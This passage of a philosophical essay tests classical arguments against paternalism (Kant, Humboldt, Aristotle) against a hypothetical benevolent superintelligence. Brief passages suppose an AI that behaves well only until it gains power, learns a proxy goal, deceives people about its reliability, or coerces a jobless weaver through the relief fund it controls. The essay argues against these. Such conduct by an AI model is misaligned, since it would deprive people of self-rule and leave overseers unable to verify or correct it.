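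In *Bildung als freie Selbsttätigkeit oder staatliche Schulorganisation?*, Pachner (2020) instead finds a break between the book and Humboldt's writings of 1809. The school plans of that year describe a single system in which each class and each half-year leads to the next. Pachner sees the greatest contradiction in a report to the king, where Humboldt wanted to plant religious feeling so deeply that it would show in people's conduct and character. He was even ready to use recommendations so urgent that they bordered on indirect compulsion, although in 1792 he had objected even to the state recommending things.

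Humboldt's advice in chapter XVI can excuse much of this. State schools had already taken root in Prussia, and a reformer who makes them freer without abolishing them follows that advice. Pachner also quotes Humboldt's remark that the book was purely theoretical and set up ideals. Besides, schools are for children, who everyone agrees need guardians. Humboldt could have said that a general education, which doesn't prepare pupils for a particular trade, helps them choose a plan of life, and chapter XIV requires parents to give their children that help.

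But in chapter XVI Humboldt lets a statesman keep old restrictions, not add new ones. He also forbids the state to use its care for minors as a pretext to develop their powers in a particular direction, and planting religious feeling to shape people's characters is hard to describe as anything else. He wrote the report for a king whose approval he needed, so he may have sounded more pious than he was. Even so, Doering's argument holds only for the universities, not for the report.

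Humboldt left the post after sixteen months because, by Doering's account, he could not carry out more drastic reforms. He had been free to judge which reforms Prussia's schools were ready for, but his superiors decided how many of them to allow.

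## Premises about the guardian: do they hold for a superintelligence?

Humboldt's superiors were human, and so was every guardian that he, Kant and Aristotle argued against. Some of their premises depend on the limits of human guardians, which a superintelligence might not share. Six premises are about the guardian:

1. Guardians are no wiser than their wards, or share their prejudices (Kant and Aristotle).
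2. Any master whom people set over themselves is human, and so needs a master too (Kant).
3. A state acts on a mass of people and cannot fit its measures to individuals (Humboldt).
4. A state considers only results, and it breeds officials (Humboldt).
5. Rulers and ruled are equal and alike, so they should take turns (Aristotle).
6. A state's influence, unlike a private benefactor's, does not weaken through competition, loss of fortune or death (Humboldt).

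We are assuming that the superintelligence means well, which nobody can guarantee at present. The AI Security Institute (2026), a British government research body, told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers cannot yet guarantee that today's AI agents will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes don't.

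### Wisdom and prejudice

Aristotle reports an argument that even the best men are unsafe rulers, because desire and passion distort their judgement, while law is "reason unaffected by desire". Doctors who fall ill call in other doctors, since they can't judge their own case well. Supporters of kingship replied that laws are general and can't provide for particular circumstances, which is why a doctor in Egypt could depart from the prescribed treatment after the fourth day. A city therefore had to choose between laws and a human ruler, and neither was both free of passion and able to adapt.

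A superintelligence might avoid this choice by judging each case on its details without anger or favouritism. The claim that guardians are no wiser than their wards also fails, because a superintelligence is by definition far wiser, at least if wisdom means predicting outcomes and knowing how to bring them about.

The claim about prejudice is harder to dismiss. A system that learns from human writing can pick up the writers' prejudices, and its makers can add their own. Great intelligence should help it correct a false belief about which trades pay well, but may not help it correct a mistaken view of which lives are worth living, because no experiment would expose the mistake. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, warns that such a system can become paternalistic if it has hidden normative beliefs, pushes users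 towards a few values and justifies this as benevolent. So the premise holds for values, even though it fails for knowledge.

A shared prejudice would also do more damage in a superintelligence than in a king. Aristotle thinks many people are harder to corrupt than one, just as a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a little. His reason is that they are unlikely to all lose their tempers and go wrong at the same moment. A million copies of one AI system would lack this protection, since they could all make the same mistake at once. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight, partly to avoid a single institutional or moral chokepoint.

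People may know some things better than a superintelligence. As Aristotle's comparison of the householder with the builder suggests, the person who lives in a house knows which room is cold in the morning. But a good builder can find this out by asking. The householder's knowledge is therefore a reason for a superintelligence to consult people, but leaving the decision to them would require a further reason.

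### A master who needs no master

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant explains why he thinks people can never fully solve the problem of just government.

1. People who live together abuse their freedom. Each wants a law that limits everyone, but exempts himself from it when he can.
2. They therefore need a master to make them obey a universally valid will, under which each can be free.
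3. They can find this master only in the human race.
4. A human master will also abuse his freedom unless someone above him can force him to obey the law. Electing several masters doesn't help, because the same is true of each of them.

Kant concludes that the highest master would have to be "just in himself, and yet a man", and that nobody can build anything perfectly straight from the crooked wood humans are made of.

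A superintelligence does not come from the human race, so the third step is false if people can build one. The fourth step depends on what Kant calls selfish animal impulses. A system with no body to feed and no children to favour might have no such impulses, and we have stipulated that it does not abuse its power for any other reason. If so, Kant's premise fails, because the superintelligence could rule without needing a master itself.

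Without the stipulation, the problem returns in a worse form, because the same crooked wood would be building the master. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the further difficulty that, even if developers specify the right objective, a model may learn a different one that merely correlated with it during training. Such a system would need a master for reasons unrelated to animal impulses. A king's ministers are usually about as clever as he is and have some chance of detecting his mistakes or lies, but a superintelligence would be much more capable than its overseers.

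Even a master who needs no master would not automatically be a guardian. Kant's master stops people from wronging one another but doesn't decide how they should be happy, and the society Kant wants him to protect gives each person the greatest freedom compatible with everyone else's. If a superintelligence were such a master, we would have a reason to let it judge lawsuits, but not to let it choose the litigants' occupations. Kant also says that a solution requires a correct idea of the constitution, long experience, and a good will ready to accept it. A superintelligence might supply the idea and make up for much of the experience, but the people living under the constitution would presumably still have to be willing to accept it.

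### Measures that fit, and fewer officials

A superintelligence that knew each person could treat each case separately. Humboldt's complaint about general measures that don't fit individuals therefore fails.

General rules, however, have advantages that individual treatment lacks. People can read them in advance, and someone who gets less than his neighbour can cite the rule and ask why. If a guardian fits every measure to the individual, people can hardly tell whether it has treated them fairly, because no one else's case is quite like theirs. Aristotle reports that a patient who suspected his doctor of taking a bribe to kill him would rather treat himself from a book. The better the evidence that a superintelligence means well, the more reason people have to prefer its individual treatment to general rules.

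Humboldt's complaint about officials mostly fails too, because able people could do other work if machines did the paperwork. But the cost of clerks also limited how much a state could supervise. Humboldt says governments too often neglect to calculate whether their resources are sufficient, and a government with almost free administration would have even less reason to check. It could supervise every household's diet and bedtime. It might also need many machine officials to watch the others. Taylor and colleagues report that it is already common to use a language model to monitor what an AI agent does.

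The remaining part of the premise is that a state can consider only results. A superintelligence could notice much more, including whether someone enjoys a job and why. Whether it acted on this would depend on its aim. If its makers had told it to raise some measure of welfare, it would act only on results, like Humboldt's state, though it could measure them better. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, because people should shape their own lives. The premise therefore holds for a superintelligence that maximises a score, but not for one that also cares how people arrive at their results.

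### Influence that does not wear out

Humboldt exaggerated how far states escape the weaknesses of a private benefactor. Frederick's religious tolerance did not last long after his death, and Aristotle objects to kingship partly because a king's sons may be no better than anybody else. A good king could refuse to pass his power on to them, but Aristotle thinks this is too much to expect of human nature. He also argues in Book VII that an unjust government cannot last, because its members will always be too few to overpower all their enemies together.

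These weaknesses of human government need not affect a superintelligence. It doesn't grow old or have sons to promote, and if one machine breaks down, a copy can continue on another. Machines could do the work of soldiers and clerks, so it would not need many supporters. Humboldt's premise therefore holds more strongly for a superintelligence than for the states he knew.

A guardian that did not die would have one advantage over a good king, since people would not have to worry about his heir. But a king's death gives people a chance to ask whether they want another king, and they would never get that chance under such a guardian. If the guardian had been wrong about something from the beginning, the mistake could last as long as the guardian did.

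Competition is the easiest to preserve of the things that weaken a private benefactor's influence. People could keep several systems from different makers and move between them. This might not last if one system became much better than the rest, because its users would have little reason to leave and its rivals would have few users. Another safeguard would be to limit a superintelligence's force. Aristotle says that a king who rules under law should have enough guards to overpower an individual or a group, but not the whole people, and he mentions someone who advised the Syracusans to allow Dionysius only that many. A superintelligence's force would be harder to measure than the size of a guard, because it may think of uses for its resources that nobody else has considered. People would be wise to leave a wide margin, and to set the limit before the superintelligence had any power.

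A private benefactor also suffers if he harms the town he lives in. A superintelligence would share less of the townspeople's lives than any official does, since it would never be out of work or need an almshouse. Stipulating that it has good will makes up for this, but the benefactor's own interest was a safeguard even if his good will failed.

### Relief for a ribbon weaver

Suppose a ribbon weaver of fifty in 1790s Prussia loses his trade because a mill undersells him. His town might help him under a poor law of the kind Humboldt attacked. The overseer might give him bread money and a place in a spinning room, the same help he gives a widow of seventy and a boy of twelve. The overseer doesn't know that the weaver has been mending his neighbours' clocks for years. If the weaver is eating, the overseer marks the case as settled in his register.

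In *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, Humboldt contrasts a sympathetic heart with "a mere hand flinging him a pittance", and the weaver receives the second kind of help. But the overseer also leaves him alone for much of the day. The weaver can find out what the law entitles him to, because it is the same for everybody. If he starts repairing clocks for money in the evenings, the overseer probably won't notice.

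Now suppose the weaver has an AI that has known him for years and can only advise him. It knows about the clocks, that he hates owing money and that his eyesight is getting worse, so it suggests a shop that repairs large clocks and works out with him what he would earn there. Its help fits him, and he has not had to deal with any officials. He may also find the AI kinder than the overseer, although Humboldt might doubt that it has the sympathetic heart he wanted.

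Laukkonen and colleagues would call this consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals. The weaver can refuse the job or ask another adviser. The main remaining worry is lasting influence. If everybody in the town has consulted the same AI since childhood, the weaver may not find anyone whose opinion of the shop, or of the AI, is independent of the AI's influence.

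Finally, suppose the same AI can also compel him. It enrols him at the clock shop and stops his relief if he stays away. The work suits him as well as before, and after a year he may be glad of it. Laukkonen and colleagues would call this technocratic imposition, because someone else is now defining or enforcing his goals. The compulsion also wrongs him, according to Kant's argument from right.

In one respect the weaver is worse off than he was under the poor law. The overseer knew too little about him to help him well, but that also made the overseer easy to evade. The AI can tell when the weaver is pretending to be ill, and it knows which threat would get him out of bed. The knowledge that made it a good adviser leaves him with fewer ways to resist its orders. The AI may not need to use force. If it controls the only relief fund and pays only people who take its advice, someone with no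 savings has little choice but to comply.

### Is a superintelligence a god among men?

A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than the people it would rule, so Aristotle's premise that rulers and ruled are equal fails for intellect. The premise still holds among human beings, including those who build or direct a superintelligence. A chief executive does not become better than other citizens because the company owns a very able machine, and could not use the machine's abilities to justify ruling them for life.

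The failure of the premise doesn't give the machine a claim to rule either, because Aristotle allows permanent rule only to someone of incomparable virtue and political capacity. He says fast runners should win races, but speed doesn't entitle anyone to a larger share of political power. A claim to office has to rest on something a state is made of, such as wealth, free birth, justice or courage. Intelligence is much more relevant to governing than speed is, but a treasurer can also use it to steal. Vander Waerdt, citing Aristotle's *Ethics*, says the faculty of practical wisdom is morally neutral in itself, because it can find the means to bad ends as well as good ones.

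Vander Waerdt argues that the heroic virtue of Aristotle's king cannot be compared with his subjects' virtue because it differs in kind. It also differs from philosophical wisdom. Plato based his philosophers' title to rule on knowledge, so a superintelligence whose only qualification was its intellect would fit his theory better than Aristotle's. In a fragment that the orator Themistius preserved, Aristotle says that philosophising would hinder a king, who should instead take the advice of people who truly philosophise. By analogy, a superintelligence with no proven virtue might advise a ruler, but it should not be one.

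We stipulated that the superintelligence has good will as well as intellect, which brings it closer to the god among men. But Aristotle expects more of a virtuous person than good will. People need courage only because they can feel fear, and temperance only because they have appetites. In a passage that Vander Waerdt quotes, Aristotle says that a god has no virtue, because a god's condition is higher than virtue. His example of heroic virtue is Homer's Hector, who so far exceeded ordinary human virtue that he seemed to be the child of a god. A superintelligence might have no human virtue to exceed. This may not matter to the people it governs, as long as it always treats them justly.

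Even if a superintelligence would rule well, its subjects would still need to know that. Aristotle requires the ruler's superiority to be "undisputed and patent" to them. A superintelligence could demonstrate its intellect by solving problems that had defeated everyone else, with answers that people could check, but it could not demonstrate its good will in the same way, because a system that only wanted power would also behave well until it had power. The superintelligence therefore matches Aristotle's exception in intellect. We have also stipulated much of the virtue, but its subjects could not verify that it had it.

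Aristotle finds some justice in excluding a person who is superior in something other than virtue. He cites the myth that the Argonauts left Heracles behind because he so far surpassed the rest of the crew. He adds that a lawgiver would do better to design the state from the start so that it never needs such a remedy. This is good advice about a superintelligence whose virtue is in doubt, because people may be unable to banish it once it has power.

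### Learning to rule without having been a citizen

Aristotle also thinks that people learn political rule by obeying, and he approves of the saying that "he who has never learned to obey cannot be a good commander". An AI system that follows instructions gets a different kind of practice, because it obeys as a servant does, while Aristotle's citizen obeys as a free man, under a magistrate whose place he may take next year. The citizen also has to live with the magistrate's decisions, so he learns what a tax costs a household partly by paying it.

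A superintelligence could learn about the tax by talking to everyone who pays it, and would probably predict its effects better than any of them. Someone who thinks that ruling well is only a matter of knowledge would consider this enough. Aristotle's comparison with generals suggests that he would disagree, since he doesn't say that a future general could interview the troopers instead of serving with them. But his reason may be that people learn such things badly from reports, and a superintelligence might not have this weakness.

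Its defenders could also point out that Aristotle requires this training for political rule, which is rule over free and equal people, and says it would be wrong to make the god among men take a turn as a subject. This is fair, but they would then have to give up the claim that the superintelligence rules politically and accept that it would be a king whose subjects are not its fellow citizens.

People could instead have the superintelligence serve an apprenticeship of some years under human magistrates who could overrule it. Aristotle thought that free young men could do even menial tasks with honour, depending on the purpose of the work. An apprenticeship would show how the superintelligence behaved when magistrates wrongly overruled it, but not how it would behave once nobody could overrule it. It would have been ruled as a citizen is only if it had a life of its own that the magistrates'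 decisions could make better or worse.

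## Premises about the governed: do they hold under a superintelligence?

A superintelligence could complete its apprenticeship without making a bad decision, and its subjects might still end up with less judgement than they had at the start. The capacity argument is mostly about those subjects, and the argument from right is about what a ruler may do to them, so a guardian's competence alone refutes neither. To see how much of each argument still holds, we can assume that the guardian makes no mistakes about the facts or about what is good for people.

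### Can anything replace practice?

The exercise premise is a claim about human learning, so it doesn't depend on who rules. But a superintelligence might change how people learn.

Suppose the woman who wants to keep an inn has a perfect teacher. It builds her an imaginary inn, with guests who behave as real guests do, lets her go bankrupt ten times in one winter, and shows her each time which decision ruined her. She would probably learn more than from ten years in a real inn, where a landlady may never find out why the guests stopped coming. The teacher has made her practice cheaper and more instructive, but she still has to do it. If it had only told her what to charge for every room, she wouldn't have learned how to set a price. So the premise still holds, although people may need far fewer real mistakes than Kant's and Humboldt's examples suggest. An imaginary inn may do less for her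 character, because she can't learn to keep calm about losing her savings if she knows they are safe.

A superintelligence might also be able to improve her judgement without practice, by altering her brain overnight. Nobody can do this now. If she woke with the judgement of someone who had kept an inn for twenty years, the exercise premise would be false, because her judgement would have grown without use. Humboldt could reply that she has not gained Bildung, which by definition comes from a person's own activity. The dispute would then be about the value premise, since he would have to explain why it matters how she got a judgement that works equally well.

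He could also ask whose judgement she has received. Twenty years of innkeeping make one landlady shrewd and another generous, and whoever alters the woman's brain has to choose between them. According to Cosmos Institute's *You Are Not a Function*, an essay that applies Humboldt's ideas to AI, anyone who defines in advance what a formed person is like has replaced formation with training. Letting the woman choose which landlady to become would remove part of the objection, but she would still need enough judgement to choose well, and she would have had to get that by practice.

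Some evidence suggests that people who leave work to machines lose skills. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who used generative AI at work and described 936 examples. The more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. In another study the paper cites, a student said autocorrect had left them unable to spell. This evidence is weak because it relies on self-reports, and someone who thinks less about a task hasn't necessarily lost the ability to do it. People may also trust AI most with work that needs little thought. But the findings fit the exercise premise, and they give no reason to expect people to keep skills they never use.

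### How help removes the need to judge

Whether people lose their practice depends on what the guardian does. In *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2009) distinguishes two ways strong help can weaken people. The helper may control an outcome so tightly that it no longer depends on the person's choices. Or people may trust the help so much that they feel no pressure to use their own strength, like some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds.

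The problem of trust gets worse as the guardian becomes more reliable. Humboldt's farmer relaxed because the inspector was usually right, and he would relax more if the inspector were always right. A superintelligence might be able to prevent this by deceiving people about how reliable its help was, but Yudkowsky objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The superintelligence could instead alter people so that they didn't relax, but Yudkowsky would rather try changing their surroundings first.

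To illustrate the problem of control, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to have at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone, so it gives you $250 and goes away. Although its contribution looks tiny, you would have ended up with a million even if you had been going to do no work, because the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole amount. He compares this with an AI that gives you a million whatever you do, after which you earn your $999,750. The second AI gives you 4,000 times as much, but every dollar you earn adds to what you have. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI helped you more and constrained you less.

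A guardian can therefore take control of someone's life while hardly intervening in it. But the capacity argument is about practice, and the person who received $250 worked and made decisions as she would have without it. If she didn't know about the guarantee, her judgement grew just as much. She lost some control over how her life turned out, which Yudkowsky thinks people can reasonably want for its own sake. This complaint is closer to the argument from right, although nobody forced her to do anything.

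A machine can be better than people at something without displacing them. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay on AI and mathematics, Gamburd (2026) discusses the mathematician Peter Sarnak's comparison with chess. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play, permanently changed the game, but masters still play, and some say they learn from its successors. They still get practice because they choose their own moves.

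Chess may be a special case, since a player who ignores the computer's advice loses only a game. Someone choosing a treatment or a mortgage has much more reason to defer. People might then keep their judgement in games but lose it everywhere else, even if no guardian forbids them to use it. Krook reports that a study by Kunst, covering more than 160 countries, found that technical change since the 1950s had greatly reduced the number of craft jobs in manufacturing. Workers then had nowhere to learn the crafts.

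The displacement premise holds for a guardian that makes people's decisions for them, but not for one that leaves them enough decisions that matter. If the guardian only gives advice, whether the premise holds depends partly on the people who consult it.

### Is judgement worth having if a machine judges better?

Good judgement is valuable partly because people without it choose badly. A guardian that makes no mistakes removes this reason for valuing judgement. An innkeeper doesn't need to recognise a dishonest brewer if the guardian always finds her an honest one. Humboldt's warning about the farmer whom a crisis catches unprepared no longer applies either, since the guardian is never unprepared. Defenders of the value premise therefore have to claim that judgement is good in itself.

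The Cosmos Institute makes this claim with a comparison to a tree, which can supply good lumber but doesn't exist for that purpose. Its essay also says that people with broadly cultivated judgement make better doctors and engineers, but it doesn't base the case for Bildung on that. This is wise, because a superintelligence might be a better doctor than any of them.

The best support for the value premise is Humboldt's view that doing matters more than having. A guardian could give people anything they can possess, including a garden in full bloom, but if it did the gardening for them, they wouldn't have the experience of doing it themselves. Gamburd quotes the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin as saying that "airdropping someone on the summit of Mount Everest is rather different from climbing it."

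For some goods, though, all that matters is having them. Yudkowsky says that someone trying to cure cancer wouldn't care who found the cure or how, as long as it worked. People can also do a lot without judging for themselves how to live. The woman at the cabinetmaker's saws and planes all day and makes excellent drawers, but the guardian chose her trade. The value premise therefore needs the further claim that deciding how to live is one of the activities that matter most. This is plausible, because such decisions shape most of what a person does afterwards. But someone who thinks pleasure is the only good will reject it, and the existence of a superintelligence doesn't show which side is right. The premise is as plausible as it was in 1792, but it has lost the practical support it had then.

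### What the guardian offers in exchange

A defender of guardianship can accept all three premises and still say that the exchange is worth it. Vander Waerdt thought that Aristotle's king gave his subjects leisure for culture, which was worth more than the practice in ruling they gave up. A superintelligence could offer more, because machines could give everybody leisure, along with food and medicine. In Aristotle's world a few people had leisure because others worked for them, though the Cosmos Institute recalls that he once imagined shuttles that wove by themselves and picks that played the lyre, so that masters would need no slaves.

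But people also need to know what to do with leisure. The Cosmos Institute notes Aristotle's observation that those who had it often spent it on piling up wealth or on bodily pleasures. Using years of free time well takes judgement about which friends to see and which books to finish. If the guardian makes these decisions too, its subjects just follow a pleasant timetable, and if it leaves the decisions to them, it is not a guardian over their private lives. The leisure reply is therefore a reason to let a superintelligence run the tax office, but not to let it choose the woman's trade.

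Krook rejects every such exchange, arguing that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were happy, and Krook cites the answer of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. But Douglass was describing people whose masters exploited them. His remark shows that white observers misunderstood their songs. It doesn't show that people under a kind guardian would be secretly miserable, and a guardian that made no mistakes about their good would notice if they were.

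Another of Krook's examples makes the absolute rule hard to accept. Krook cites a study of insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. People who give up driving lose a skill and a little freedom, and many would accept that to avoid injuring someone. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because it is raining. This is a worse trade, because deciding how much risk a friendship is worth helps form your character in a way that braking in time mostly doesn't.

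Defenders of guardianship also tend to credit the guardian with goods that people could have without one. A superintelligence could supply most of its benefits, such as cures and cheap food, without making anyone's decisions. The woman would be well fed and healthy with or without a guardian, so the guardian adds only the difference between a good life as a cabinetmaker and a somewhat less successful one as an innkeeper. That difference has to outweigh everything she would have learned by choosing. On this comparison, the weight premise looks strong for choices of occupation, friends and beliefs, but it fails when a bad choice would be fatal and making it would teach the person little.

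People who accept the exchange may also become unable to tell whether it is still a good one. The Cosmos Institute suggests that people who use AI well today rely on judgement they formed before they had it, and asks what will happen when nobody has formed judgement without AI. The grandchildren of those who accept the exchange might be content with the guardian only because they couldn't imagine living without it. They would be right to trust it, by stipulation, but would have no good way of knowing that.

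### Force, and consent that a machine can predict

No premise in Kant's argument from right concerns the ruler's competence. A guardian that forces people into the lives it thinks best for them wrongs them even if it never makes a mistake. The argument therefore applies unchanged to a superintelligence, though still only where someone uses force.

The argument becomes harder to accept, though. Suppose a man will die at fifty unless he takes a medicine that would let him live to ninety, and he refuses it because he dislikes the taste. If a human doctor wanted to force him, we could object that the doctor might be wrong, but here we know the guardian is right. Kant's argument still forbids force. Someone who would force the medicine on him to give him forty more years believes that welfare can outweigh freedom, and Kant's premises don't refute this belief because they assume it is false.

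A guardian that can predict people perfectly might claim to have their consent. It knows that the woman would agree to cabinetmaking after a week's thought, so it acts without waiting for her to decide. OpenAI rejects this reasoning in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its AI models to behave. In the October 2026 version, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already made the choice it expects.

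This seems right even when the prediction is certain. A shopkeeper who knows that you will buy a coat next Tuesday still may not take the money from your account today. The woman's agreement matters because she gives it, and predicting it correctly is no substitute for her giving it.

Actual consent is different, because she can agree to obey the guardian in a particular matter, as a patient agrees to an operation, and the guardian then does her no wrong by holding her to the plan. Kant would not let her give up her judgement permanently, so she has to be able to withdraw from any general arrangement. The capacity argument matters to the argument from right here, because after thirty years of obedience she may still have the right to dismiss the guardian but no longer have the confidence to use it.

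### Advisers and rulers in recent writing

Most recent writers who use Kant or Humboldt to criticise AI think of it as an adviser, so they are making the capacity argument. In The Guardian's *Our king, our priest, our feudal lord* (2025), de Weck describes driving through Marseille with a friend who wanted to turn right. De Weck, who was tired, followed the navigation app Waze straight on instead and got stuck at a construction site. The article connects this with Kant's definition of immaturity.

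The friend was also giving directions, which complicates the comparison. A driver who obeyed the friend without thinking would have been just as immature, but would have arrived sooner. The app's mistake makes the story persuasive, but the driver would have been just as dependent if the road had been clear. The title's comparison to kings and feudal lords is also imperfect, because a driver can ignore Waze.

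The Cosmos Institute also has in mind AI that serves as an adviser or a tool. It worries about an "autocomplete for life", in which people gradually hand over their judgement, and it wants AI to preserve the struggle through which people learn. Its essay calls Bildung an effort to form people whom no state, market or algorithm can reduce to an instrument. Even an adviser that gives no orders could therefore do political harm, by leaving people less able to resist orders from others.

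Gamburd is concerned with an authority that people choose to accept, and adds "a machine that proves for me" to Kant's book, pastor and doctor. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand software agents had produced the proof in eighty-eight hours. The proof was 166 pages long, with 616,000 lines of code for a program that checks proofs, and as far as Gamburd knew nobody had read it in full.

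Gamburd distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone why a statement is true, from a certificate, which establishes only that it is true. Mathematicians already accept many results they have not checked, but Gamburd compares these to promissory notes, because anyone with the training could read the proofs. A proof too long or strange for any human to follow would be more like an article of faith. Gamburd presumes people can still read the 166-page proof, so the warning is about future proofs. The warning fits Kant's 1784 essay better than his attack on fatherly government, because nobody forces mathematicians to accept a proof.

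Krook, who draws on Mill rather than Humboldt and hardly uses Kant, describes an AI that begins as an adviser and ends as a ruler. People let software choose their songs, then their partners and jobs, until an AI that acts in humanity's interest places everyone under a conservatorship, an American legal term for guardianship over an adult. But a judge imposes a conservatorship, unlike a playlist, which people choose to use. Krook also says the AI would be justified because we would decide worse than it does. By that standard, every adult would be a ward, although Krook acknowledges that courts treat conservatorship as a last resort for people they consider incapable.

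Krook's main case is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs from 2008 to 2021 while she kept performing around the world. She told a court in 2021 that she wanted her life back. Krook likens her situation to life under a superintelligence, even one that decides in people's best interests. But Spears complained that other people controlled her life and money, not that her judgement had declined. Her case supports the argument from right better than it supports Krook's main fear, the gradual loss of skills.

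OpenAI's published principles also describe an adviser. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 revision, asks models to use judgement where their instructions run out while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the revision's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That aim answers the capacity argument, and the rule against the model deciding in the user's place answers the argument from right.

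These are aims, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document. Most of the document's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Newsroom America lists support for human agency among the new defaults, so a user who finds thinking tiresome may be able to turn this support off, as Kant's paying customer presumably would. OpenAI could stop him only by overruling his wishes for his own good.

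### A guardian that only keeps the peace

Humboldt's state would provide security and leave everything else to the people. A superintelligence in this role would satisfy the argument from right, since it would use force only against people who violated others' rights. It would also avoid most of the capacity argument, because the woman would choose her own trade and bargain with her brewers, and if she managed the inn badly it would fail.

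Yudkowsky proposes something similar, a world with better rules that are stable and clear enough for people to use for their own purposes. The model is a court that follows precedent, so that people can plan around its decisions. Yudkowsky observes that nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane. People understand that gravity has no exceptions, so they learn to build aeroplanes. If a guardian never made exceptions, its subjects would have no reason to plead with it and more reason to rely on themselves.

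Yudkowsky's rules could go beyond security to include a fixed payment to everyone, like the million dollars in the example, which Humboldt would have counted as positive welfare. The rest of a person's income would still depend on her own efforts, although the payment might make her less eager to work. A harder problem, raised by a reader commenting on the essay, is that rules good enough to improve the world might be so complicated that following them would feel like dealing with another mind. Yudkowsky concedes that modern law already has this problem, because nobody can know all of it.

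Two objections to this guardian remain. The first is that if it makes the laws as well as enforcing them, its subjects never rule, so they don't develop the practical wisdom Aristotle associated with ruling and are not citizens in Kant's sense. It could enforce laws that people made themselves, but then it would sometimes have to enforce bad ones. The second is that it would withhold too much. A guardian that could end a plague but only kept the peace would let people die for the sake of their self-formation. It could instead publish the cure and let people decide whether to take it. Humboldt objected even to official recommendations, but publishing the cure would leave people more to decide than withholding it would.

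### A tutor that withdraws

A tutor that gave people harder decisions as they improved, and then left, would answer the capacity argument most directly, because its purpose would be to develop their powers. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictures a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background and vanishing when people no longer need it.

The tutor would have to refuse some requests. If the woman asked what to charge for a room, it might ask her what the inn across the road charged. This might infuriate her, since she is an adult and wanted a number. But refusing doesn't force her to do anything, so it doesn't wrong her under Kant's argument, especially if she can ask someone else. The tutor would wrong her if it ran the inn until it thought her ready, because she could already run her own life. A tutor for competent adults therefore satisfies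 both arguments only if they can dismiss it.

Humboldt relied on a statesman's genius to recognise when people were ripe for freedom. An infallible tutor would recognise that moment, but some people might prefer never to reach it. The tutor could offer them practice and refuse to do everything for them, but it couldn't make them want to learn.

The companies that build such tutors may also prefer that pupils keep using them. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* mentions a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. A company that took this seriously could test whether its users got better at making decisions without the AI, though it might lose some customers if they did.

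### A guardian that allows argument but not disobedience

Frederick, as Kant describes him, let his subjects argue as much as they liked, as long as they obeyed. A superintelligence that did the same in every part of life would not answer the argument from right, because the woman would still have to go to the workshop. It would only partly answer the capacity argument, since arguing about decisions gives people less practice than making them.

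This arrangement would work worse under a perfect guardian than it did under a king. Kant defended the freedom to write partly because rulers make mistakes and need to hear about them. If the guardian never made any, no pamphlet would give it a reason to change a law, and writers would eventually notice. They might go on arguing and learn something from it, as students do from problems with the answers at the back of the book. But Kant hoped that free thought would eventually change how governments treated people. This guardian would change only if it decided to hand decisions over to its subjects for the sake of their growth, which would make it a tutor.

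People also can't argue about reasons they can't follow. Suppose the guardian published every law with a justification as long as the Navier–Stokes proof and checkable only by machine. Its subjects could confirm that the reasoning was valid, but they couldn't discuss it. Gamburd recalls that Hobbes let the sovereign decide what people must publicly profess about miracles, while each person could privately believe it or not. Subjects who couldn't understand their guardian's reasons would have little more freedom of mind than that, even if it let them print whatever they liked. To give them more freedom, the guardian would have to prefer laws it could explain to them, even when a law that nobody understood would work slightly better.
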